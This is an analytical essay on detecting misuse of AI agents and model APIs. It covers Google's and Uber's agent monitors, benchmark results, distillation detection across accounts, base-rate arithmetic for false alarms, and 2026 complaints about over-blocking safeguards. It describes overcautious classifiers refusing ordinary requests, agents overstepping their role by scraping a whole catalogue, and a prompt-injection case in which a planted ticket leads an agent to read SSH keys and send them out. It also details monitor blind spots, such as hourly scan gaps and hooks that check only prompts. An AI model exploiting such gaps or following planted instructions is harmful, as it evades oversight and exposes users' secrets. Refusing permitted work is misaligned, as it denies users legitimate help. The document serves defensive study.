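Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works without labelled attacks from customers. It entered private preview in September 2026 for agents that developers build with Google's Agent Development Kit and run on its platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan all traffic and flag unusual sessions. A language model then assesses whether the agent in each flagged session has gone beyond its intended role and generates an explanation. The last layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

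*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. A classifier that examined each call separately would find nothing to flag, and a check on the order of tools might also miss the behaviour, because the agent only repeats a permitted step.

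The number of calls is unusual, however, and the statistical layer can detect that with little compute. It can't distinguish an employee doing an annual stock check from someone copying the catalogue for a competitor. The language model is more likely to distinguish them, because it can compare the user's request with the agent's instructions. Sometimes even the full session doesn't contain enough information, since both users might type the same request.

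A company that knows its own business could identify abnormal behaviour with a rule, for example that no customer may retrieve more than 500 items in one session. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, says Google is working on letting its customers describe such anomalies in ordinary language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic.

The preview includes detectors for tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, failures that spread from step to step, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive resource use. It works only if the operator records the content of prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry doesn't do by default. It also runs out of band, so it can't stop a tool call.

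Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation, suggested actions and a score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. The stock check and the theft are both true anomalies, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would not mean a 90% chance of an attack. The overview gives no recall or false positive rate for the system.

According to *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google has reported results for a detector it added in December 2026 to find sessions that waste tokens. In these sessions, a user demands an enormous amount of text in one reply, the agent keeps rewriting its last answer without going back to the source material, or the user keeps asking for more variations with no finished result in view. The detector first looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token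 use from one reply to the next. Google's Gemini model then analyses the suspicious sessions, because a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts can use just as many tokens as someone running up a bill.

Google tested the system on simulated reviews of legal documents. The share of deliberately wasteful sessions it caught rose from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. Pogorelec does not say how many sessions were tested or how many false alarms the older detectors already raised. The checks run about two minutes behind the conversation, which is soon enough to end an overnight loop. They would be too late for the catalogue, because an agent that fetched 100 items a second would have retrieved 12,000 by then.

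### Uber's ADR: from laptop to verdict

The fullest account of trace-based detection in use at a company comes from Uber. Its system, ADR ("Agentic AI Detection and Response"), had been running for more than ten months when Li and colleagues described it in May 2026. By then it had reached over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

Detection starts with a sensor on employees' MacBooks. Coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep local databases and cache files of their sessions. The sensor reads these files and pieces together each session from the scattered entries, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It adds lists of the tool servers the agent could reach and the software packages installed on the machine. One run takes 0.182 seconds on average, so employees are unlikely to notice it.

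ADR's sensor runs only once an hour. If an agent leaks a key just after a run, the leak can go unreported for almost an hour, and the average delay is about half an hour. Most of ADR is therefore useful for discovering and investigating incidents but cannot prevent them.

A language model (GPT-4o in the published tests) then triages each session, looking for signs such as wording typical of prompt injection, requests that touch passwords or permissions, and risky combinations of individually harmless steps. It is instructed to close only clearly harmless sessions and pass on anything doubtful.

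A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates what remains. It can look things up in three places, and it chooses which ones a case requires:

- The source code of the tools shows what a tool really does. A tool that describes itself as a text formatter might also send the text to an outside server.
- A threat-intelligence library describes known attack techniques and what to look for.
- A policy store contains the company's security rules, because some actions are harmless in general but forbidden at Uber.

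Analysts write some entries in the threat library. Others come from an automated red team, in which language models generate variations on known attacks and test them in an isolated environment before the detector is deployed. Useful discoveries go into the library, and the investigating model can use them immediately, without retraining.

In the ticket session, an agent asked to summarise a Jira ticket reads SSH keys and contacts the web. This design supplements the trace with source code, which shows what the web tool does with its input, and policies, which state whether an agent may open key files. Li and colleagues staged a similar attack, in which a malicious email created a ticket with planted instructions. ADR flagged the injection, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer. It also detected a simulated attack in an internal security competition. Both were controlled exercises,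 so they show that the system can follow a long chain of events but not how often it does.

### The benchmark and its zero

To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, with 729 tools. The attacks cover 17 techniques and come from public incident reports, earlier benchmarks and Uber's own records. GPT-4 wrote many of the harmless tasks.

ADR was compared with three other detectors, ALRPHFS, GuardAgent and Meta's LlamaFirewall. ALRPHFS matches an agent's behaviour against 301 known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent checks behaviour against 47 security policies.

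| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 260 | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ADR caught more attacks than any other system tested and raised no false alarms, while the others flagged 12–15% of harmless tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favours ADR because its developers designed the benchmark and only ADR could look up the tools' source code. They also describe the LlamaFirewall they tested as Llama Guard 3 with some fixed rules, whereas Meta describes a different combination of detectors.

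By the formula that Gao uses to set thresholds, finding no false positives in 260 tasks also shows with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below about 1.15%. At Uber's volume of 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 1.15% would produce about 115 false alarms a day, while a rate of 0.01% would produce about one. The benchmark is too small to distinguish between these rates. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

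ADR's zero false-positive rate did not hold in another test in the same work. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 attacks but wrongly flagged three of 55 harmless tasks (5.5%). LlamaFirewall caught 37 of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless tasks.

ADR's recall on Uber's benchmark is uncertain too. It caught 28 of 42 attacks, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 52% to 79%. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Five is a small sample, but a low rate for these attacks would make sense because an agent that misuses its legitimate access leaves a trace much like that of an agent doing its job.

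Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without access to source code, recall fell from 67% to 57%, and without the threat library it fell to 59%. Removing the policies made almost no difference, apparently because most of the attacks broke obvious security principles that the model didn't need to look up.

When triage was removed and the investigating model read every session, recall rose to about 80% and two false alarms appeared. Triage had therefore been closing some real attacks as harmless, despite its instructions to pass on anything doubtful. It also saved little money. Each task cost $0.031 without triage and $0.024 with it, a difference of about $70 a day for 10,000 sessions of similar length. The saving was small because both stages use large language models, whereas in most cascades the first stage is far cheaper than the second. A task that triage closes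 still costs $0.017, compared with $0.029 for one that gets the full investigation.

False alarms are a better argument for keeping triage. Two false alarms in 260 is a rate of 0.8%, which would give Uber's analysts about 77 more alerts a day if live traffic resembled the benchmark. A company with fewer sessions or more at stake might reasonably choose the higher recall. Both estimates are based on very few cases, and newer models would probably change them.

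### ADR's alerts in daily use

Analysts reviewed the sessions that ADR passed to them in the live system and judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Another 17% were correct but not malicious, and came mainly from Uber's own security staff testing the company's defences. The remaining 49% were false alarms.

The perfect benchmark score is compatible with a queue that is half false alarms. The benchmark contains one attack for every six harmless tasks, but attacks are extremely rare in real traffic, which lowers precision. If, hypothetically, ten alerts a day were real problems, there would be about 14 false alarms a day, or 0.14% of 10,000 sessions. A detector with that false alarm rate would have about a 70% chance of getting through 260 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

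The harmless sessions are also harder to classify than the benchmark's. Most false alarms came from sessions with a lot of context, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Li and colleagues argue that many of these were cautious escalations of complicated cases rather than errors in the benchmark's sense. This distinction matters for judging the model, but much less for the analyst, who has to read the session either way.

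The correct but harmless alerts show a different weakness. An authorised security test involves a real attack, so its trace looks like one. The detector would need information about the tester's job to treat the test differently, and Li and colleagues conclude that ADR should consider who the user is.

Analysts see only the sessions that ADR flags, so nobody knows how many attacks the live system missed.

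### Why the credential check moved inline

ADR found hundreds of serious cases, across 26 categories, in which employees' agent sessions had sent passwords, access keys and similar secrets outside the company. Uber replaced the exposed credentials, but there were too many alerts to review by hand, and each one arrived in an hourly report, after the secret had already left.

Uber therefore added a check inside the agents. In late 2025, Cursor and Claude Code introduced "hooks", which run a company's own script at fixed points in an agent's work. The script can watch, change or block what passes through. Uber's script scans each prompt before it reaches the agent and blocks any that appear to contain a secret.

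The script uses no language model. It combines text patterns with a test of how random a string looks. Patterns work because many credentials have a fixed format, with a known opening and length. The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>*,

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A string of one repeated letter has an entropy of 0, and a string that uses 16 different characters equally often has an entropy of 4. Machine-generated keys score high, and placeholders such as "xxxxxxxx" score low. Entropy alone would cause many false alarms in programming work, because file checksums and version identifiers also look random.

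Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the check flagged 212 different strings. Of these, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The reasoning system, which used two large models and three sources of background information, had a precision of 34%, or 51% if the authorised security tests count as correct.

Li and colleagues found that simple checks work well for secrets with fixed formats but fail for attacks that can only be recognised in context. A check can identify an access key almost entirely from the string itself, but judging whether an agent should have opened a file requires knowing what the user asked, what the tool does and what the company allows.

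High precision also made it acceptable for the check to block prompts. A false alarm means a developer has to edit the prompt and send it again, but there were only six in hundreds of thousands of sessions. The full investigation would be unsuitable for blocking even if it were as precise, because it takes about 30 seconds to analyse a session that needs it.

The 97.2% doesn't measure how many secrets the check missed. It may miss a password made of ordinary words, which has no fixed format and may not look random. The check also reads prompts, so it can stop an employee from pasting a key into a request, but in the ticket session the agent opens the key file itself after the prompt has passed. Uber would need another hook on the tool call to stop that. Without one, it would learn of it from the sensor's next hourly run.

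## Detecting patterns across many requests and accounts

Some misuse, unlike a password pasted into a prompt, leaves no clear sign even in a whole session. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its users as human, but most of the profiles were Claude. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

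### What appears only in aggregate

The best-documented abuse of this kind is mass querying to copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and Google forbid others to distill theirs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an approximate example of a prompt used for copying, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support insights with complete reasoning. A real analyst might type the same thing, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

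One AI lab repeatedly probed Claude, sending more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would expose the model's private reasoning. Most failed, according to Anthropic, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked. With so many requests, a detector that judged each one separately would have been more likely to miss at least one.

A single operator may also use many accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. The operator's program requested 15 headlines at a time, and Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account.

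Sudden changes in volume or cost can reveal a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider sees an established customer whose traffic has changed, and the customer may see a larger bill. Dorothy Denning's profiles of normal use suit this case well because the customer, unlike a newly created account, has a history.

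### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Researchers first developed detectors for repeated queries to protect image classifiers. Juuti, Szyller and Marchal (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a test on the distribution of an account's queries. The detector measures the distances between successive images. For ordinary users these distances tend to follow a bell curve, while artificial images made to explore a model produce a different shape. As *D-ADD* (2025) explains, PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

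*W* = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>d*<sub>(*i*)</sub>)² / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*)².

Here *d*<sub>(*i*)</sub> are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *d̄* is their mean, and the constants *a<sub>i</sub>* make *W* close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. The detector raises an alarm when *W* falls too low. Juuti and colleagues reported that it caught every copying attack known at the time with no false positives. But *D-ADD*, which proposes a different defence, found the test insensitive to differences among natural images, so the detector can miss later copying methods.

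In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed stateful detection, so called because the detector remembers earlier queries. It was meant for attackers who send many slightly different images while searching for one that the classifier gets wrong. For each new image, the detector finds the *k* most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances:

*D* = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d<sub>k</sub>*) / *k*.

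A small *D* means the account has already sent many near-copies. Blacklight, published in 2022, replaced the distances with hashes, which are short codes computed from overlapping pieces of each image. Two images that share many codes are probably near-copies. Looking up codes is much faster than measuring the distance to every stored image, and Blacklight could compare queries across all accounts.

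The same calculations work on text if the operator converts each prompt into an embedding. Comparing one prompt with every one of 10 million stored embeddings of 1,000 numbers each takes about 10 billion multiplications, but an approximate index can reduce that number. The harder problem is that legitimate users often send repetitive prompts. A company that processes 50,000 invoices a day sends the same instructions 50,000 times, and a detector built to find near-copies would flag it at once.

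Providers therefore look for more than similarity. Anthropic uses classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" to find distillation in API traffic, and separate tools to find coordinated accounts. It lists three signs of a copying campaign: huge volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. The invoice company shows the first two, so content and coordination between accounts are probably the main ways to tell it apart from a copying campaign. Anthropic doesn't publish the algorithms or their error rates, so they can't be compared with PRADA or Blacklight.

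### Keeping a running total for each account

A detector can also add up evidence that is too weak to justify an alert on its own. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for signs of model copying and raises an alert at 0.8. The system also totals each account's scores and raises an alert when the total reaches 100. In the invented figures below, every request from a given account gets the same score.

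| Account | Requests per day | Score per request | Alert from a plain total | Alert with an allowance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 20 | 0.02 | After 250 days | Never |
| Copier | 1,000 | 0.30 | After 334 requests (8 hours) | After 400 requests (10 hours) |
| Contract-review company | 20,000 | 0.02 | After 5,000 requests (6 hours) | Never |
| Publisher of worked maths problems | 20,000 | 0.06 | After 1,667 requests (2 hours) | After 10,000 requests (12 hours) |

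None of these requests scores near 0.8. The plain total catches the copier, but it flags both legitimate companies sooner, because at 20,000 requests a day even tiny scores add up quickly.

The last column shows a common remedy. The system subtracts an allowance *k* from every score and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s<sub>t</sub>* − *k*).

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the score of request *t*. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, and first used it for quality control in factories. With *k* = 0.05, the contract-review company's total stays at zero however many requests it sends. The publisher still crosses the threshold, because it asks for step-by-step solutions and its requests therefore look a little like a copier's. Raising *k* to 0.1 would keep the publisher below the threshold and delay the copier's alert only to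 the 500th request, but a copier whose requests scored 0.09 would then never trigger an alert.

An operator can run some account-level checks without reading any content. In a joint September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum or run at the scale of a large business. Round-the-clock use of a flat-rate subscription priced for one person, for example, would look unusual.

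SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that someone copying a model by collecting its answers can be hard to distinguish from a large business or a team running benchmarks. Behavioural rules can therefore flag legitimate customers and miss copiers. False flags matter more because the agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A wrongly flagged customer might keep its access but could get worse answers without knowing why.

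### Linking accounts to one operator

If the copier in the table spreads its 1,000 daily requests over 100 accounts, each account's total rises by 2.5 a day and takes 40 days to reach 100. If the detector recognises that one operator controls all the accounts and adds their scores together, the alert again comes after 400 requests.

Real campaigns can be spread even more thinly. These averages come from figures that Anthropic published in September:

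| Campaign attributed to | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Many accounts were probably active for only part of the period, so their rates on active days would have been higher. Even so, a volume limit that caught Alibaba's accounts could easily miss Moonshot's, because six requests a day is light use for one person.

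A provider links accounts by looking for details they share. Anthropic found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the campaign it attributed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. SecureWorld reports that the agencies' advisory includes similar registration details among its signs. The provider can draw a graph in which each account is a point and each shared detail is a line between accounts, then look for clusters.

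Some shared details are much stronger evidence than others that accounts are related. Thousands of strangers may share the internet address of a university or a commercial VPN, while three accounts with the same payment card are probably related. One simple method gives each shared detail the weight log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the service and *n* is the number that have the detail. On a service with a million accounts, a card used by three of them gets a weight of about 18, and an address used by 3,000 gets about 8. A detector that ignored this difference could treat everyone at a university as a single suspicious customer.

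Correctly linking accounts to a group doesn't show that every account did something wrong. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. Conversely, one account that looked like a single user turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A profile of normal behaviour built from that account would mix all these customers together and would not describe any one of them.

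Resellers also make it harder to link whole campaigns. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shared infrastructure may identify the company selling access rather than the lab buying it.

### What providers disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the switch alone would be weak evidence, but accounts that switch together are easier to link.

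By September, Anthropic had described campaigns by seven labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three labs. Better detection may account for some of the increase. The figures also include only what Anthropic found and could attribute, so they are little help in estimating what share of copying it misses.

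The September report also explains why Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a cluster before acting. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now also asks some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Stricter checks can also put off honest customers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

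Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google's systems recognised it in real time and reduced the risk, so at least some of this detection runs fast enough to affect the answers. However, the prompts appear to have shared a distinctive instruction that a classifier might have recognised in a single request, so the case is weaker evidence for detection across accounts than Anthropic's.

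OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a national-security law journal. Because the same labs query several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise the effort or what legal protection the companies would have.

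### What automated systems found and what investigators found

Many of Anthropic's published cases depended on people, although its disclosures make its detection sound largely automatic. The September report describes nine influence operations and how Anthropic found each. Internal detections, which presumably means automated flags, uncovered two. One was a platform aimed at Malaysian voters that managed about 1,000 fake social media accounts, and the other was a set of four Claude accounts producing material for Russian state media. Investigators found five more, including the Bangladeshi operation. Outside tips led to the last two. A research group had been following a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI had noticed a repeat offender from Kenya on its own platform.

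Two out of nine doesn't estimate the share of misuse that automated systems catch, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable. The routine abuse that software blocks every day would not be among them. An investigation can also begin with an automated flag or use one later. In a case involving Chinese software for attacking air defences, investigators found the activity, and material that the safeguards had flagged helped them connect the account to military research institutions.

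The division of labour is less clear for distillation. Classifiers and account-linking tools can find a suspicious cluster, but Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to each lab. To name the lab, Anthropic needed evidence that a running total can't provide. In February, it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

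Investigators were also useful when the purpose of someone's work became clear only over many sessions. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and no single session showed what the project was for. Anthropic discovered the group's work during an investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

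Investigators can then turn what they learn into automated rules. Anthropic built detectors for the "behavioral signatures" of several of the influence operations. The Bangladeshi program, for example, always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, a combination that few other customers are likely to want. Signature rules like this can find the same operation on a new account within a few requests, but not a different operation.

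Broader searches require more human judgment. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some could have had both medical and military uses, and the company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work.

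## False alarms: why they dominate and what they cost

Anthropic's investigators could assess 35 biological research efforts one at a time because there were so few. A detector that scores every request to a large service flags far more cases, and most of them are harmless even when the detector is very accurate.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, roughly the flag rate of Anthropic's production system. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 alerts are real, a precision of about 1.8%.

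Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. A share π*r* of all traffic is both malicious and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With π = 0.00001, precision is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0005), or 1.8% again. Perfect recall, catching all 100 attacks, would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 15%.

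At other base rates, with recall still at 90%, the precision would be:

| Malicious share of traffic | Precision at a 0.05% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.001% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 47% |

A second detector that rechecks the alerts has an easier task, because 1.8% of the alerts are attacks, compared with 0.001% of all traffic. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 real and 50 false alerts would remain, for a precision of 62%. The gain is smaller when both detectors make the same mistakes.

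In 1999, Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to intrusion detection. He imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that writes a million audit records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught everything, and 58% at a more plausible recall of 70%. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep false alarms down to 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the attacks.

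His limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on the base rate he assumed. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be about π*r*. That is about 1 in 111,000 for the service with 10 million requests, and about 1 in 1,100 for a service where one request in 1,000 is an attack.

### When people have to read the alerts

If an analyst needs five minutes for each of the 5,090 alerts, a day's alerts take 424 hours, which is 53 eight-hour shifts. A team of five can read 480 alerts a day. If they pick alerts at random, they will see eight or nine of the 90 real ones, so the service catches under 9% of attacks even though the detector's recall is 90%. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would help if real attacks tend to score higher than false alarms.

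Analysts may also stop taking the alerts seriously. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all, just as guards become lax when a building's alarm often goes off for nothing. He did not measure this, and he left the question of how much precision an analyst needs to future research. At a precision of 1.8%, though, analysts have a clear incentive to ignore alerts, because one who closes every alert unread is right 98% of the time. Uber's analysts have far more reason to read theirs, since only 49% of them are false alarms.

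### Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed attack costs *M*. If a request has probability *p* of being an attack, flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and letting it through costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed attack does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. This means blocking some requests that are almost 99.9% likely to be harmless.

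*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, assigns weights to the errors of its cyber-misuse detectors: 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing attacks, and 2 for wrongly flagging harmless security questions. The weights apply to error rates, so one extra percentage point of flagged ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra percentage points of missed attacks. The validation data contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the final comparison of detectors but not the choice of thresholds.

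This example compares three possible thresholds for an invented detector. Each threshold's total is the sum of its two percentages, each multiplied by its weight. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total.

| Threshold | Ordinary requests flagged | Attacks missed | Total with weights 50 and 5 | Total with weights 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01% | 30% | 150.5 | 1,500.5 |
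| Medium | 0.05% | 10% | 52.5 | 502.5 |
| Low | 0.5% | 6% | 55 | 325 |

The medium threshold is narrowly the best under Google's weights. An operator who gives missed attacks ten times as much weight would choose the low threshold. On the service with 10 million requests, that operator would catch four more attacks a day and wrongly flag about 45,000 more requests.

When attacks are rare, Google's weights of 50 and 5 favor security over convenience, even though the larger weight is on false alarms. On the same service, one percentage point of harmless traffic is about 100,000 requests, while ten percentage points of attacks are ten attacks. The weights treat these as equal, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as only 100 false alarms. An operator that copies the weights without a rough idea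 of the base rate could therefore make a trade-off it didn't intend.

The low weight on security questions also means that people who ask them get more false alarms. The probe the team selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7% respectively. Tests with trigger words showed a similar concentration of errors. The team considers occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable, but the probe would flag about one in 15 requests from a security engineer who asks such questions all day.

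### Blocked requests, dead sessions and suspended customers

When a detector acts without an analyst, its mistakes directly affect the user, and how much depends on what happens after the flag. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes a flagged request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. The user may barely notice the difference on a simple question.

A false alarm does more damage when it interrupts an agent's work. Mike Loukides, a technology writer, had a daily task in which Claude read about a dozen news sites and summarised the most important articles. After a couple of months, the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 stopped it. Loukides asked another Claude session why, and its answer was that the cause was the task's description of the site Hacker News, which mentioned "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Claude had written that description,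 and it was inaccurate. The explanation was only a guess, because the detector is separate from the model, but the task ran in a new session after Loukides corrected the text.

The original session never recovered. It returned the same error for every prompt, even a request to save the corrected file. According to Claude, the safeguards evaluate the entire conversation, so the text that caused the first flag also caused later prompts to be flagged. One false alarm can then make the user lose a whole session's work.

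Some detectors also act on the account. OpenAI runs additional checks on certain GPT-5.6 models when an account has recently sent many requests that look risky. OpenAI warns that these checks can temporarily apply to every request from the account, on any subject, and that new suspicious activity extends them. Activity in either ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex can affect the other. A notice about the checks does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. The user can retry with a faster, weaker model or report a mistake, but a report does not immediately lift the checks.

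Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious traffic from the customer's product passes certain thresholds. If the customer does not identify which end user sent each request, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. A company serving 10,000 people might lose the model for all of them because of one person's requests. If the customer attaches a unique identifier to each user, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

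False alarms are not random, so waiting for repeated flags won't filter them out as well as it would random errors. At a uniform false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 200 requests a day would trigger one about every ten days. If all 200 were harmless security questions and the detector flagged 6.7% of them, that person would trigger about 13 a day. A limit on the number of flags could therefore catch security engineers as well as attackers.

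### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and planned to switch from checking accounts to checking single requests in most cases. Its later rules for GPT-5.6 still include both kinds of check.

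Vaughan (2026) counted dozens of false alarms reported by the end of April on GitHub, where Codex users file bug reports, in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on a developer's blog. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), an August post, lists six reports with a common pattern: everyday programming words such as "token" and "scan" seemed to trigger the classifier, and the flag then affected unrelated sessions on the same account. Users can't see inside the classifier, so the trigger words are their best guess.

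Claude Opus 4.7 drew similar complaints in April. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* cites The Register for a count of more than 30 GitHub reports that month from Claude Code users, whose examples included prompts in Russian, computational biology and teaching material for cybersecurity courses. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, an apparent staff member wrote that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6 and were producing many false positives on legitimate code. Another user there reported that *Claude opus 4.7* refused to change a setting from "true" to "false".

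Complaints from blocked users show that false alarms happen and what triggers some of them, but not how often they happen. Thirty complaints could mean that 30 users were blocked, or that 30,000 were and most switched to another model without complaining. The number of complaints also rises when a product gains users, even if its classifier stays the same. Outsiders can't check every complaint, because they rarely have the full conversation that the classifier scored.

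Claburn (2026) reported in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Claburn asked the company to quantify refusals and received no immediate answer, so the flag rate was known but the false positive rate was not.

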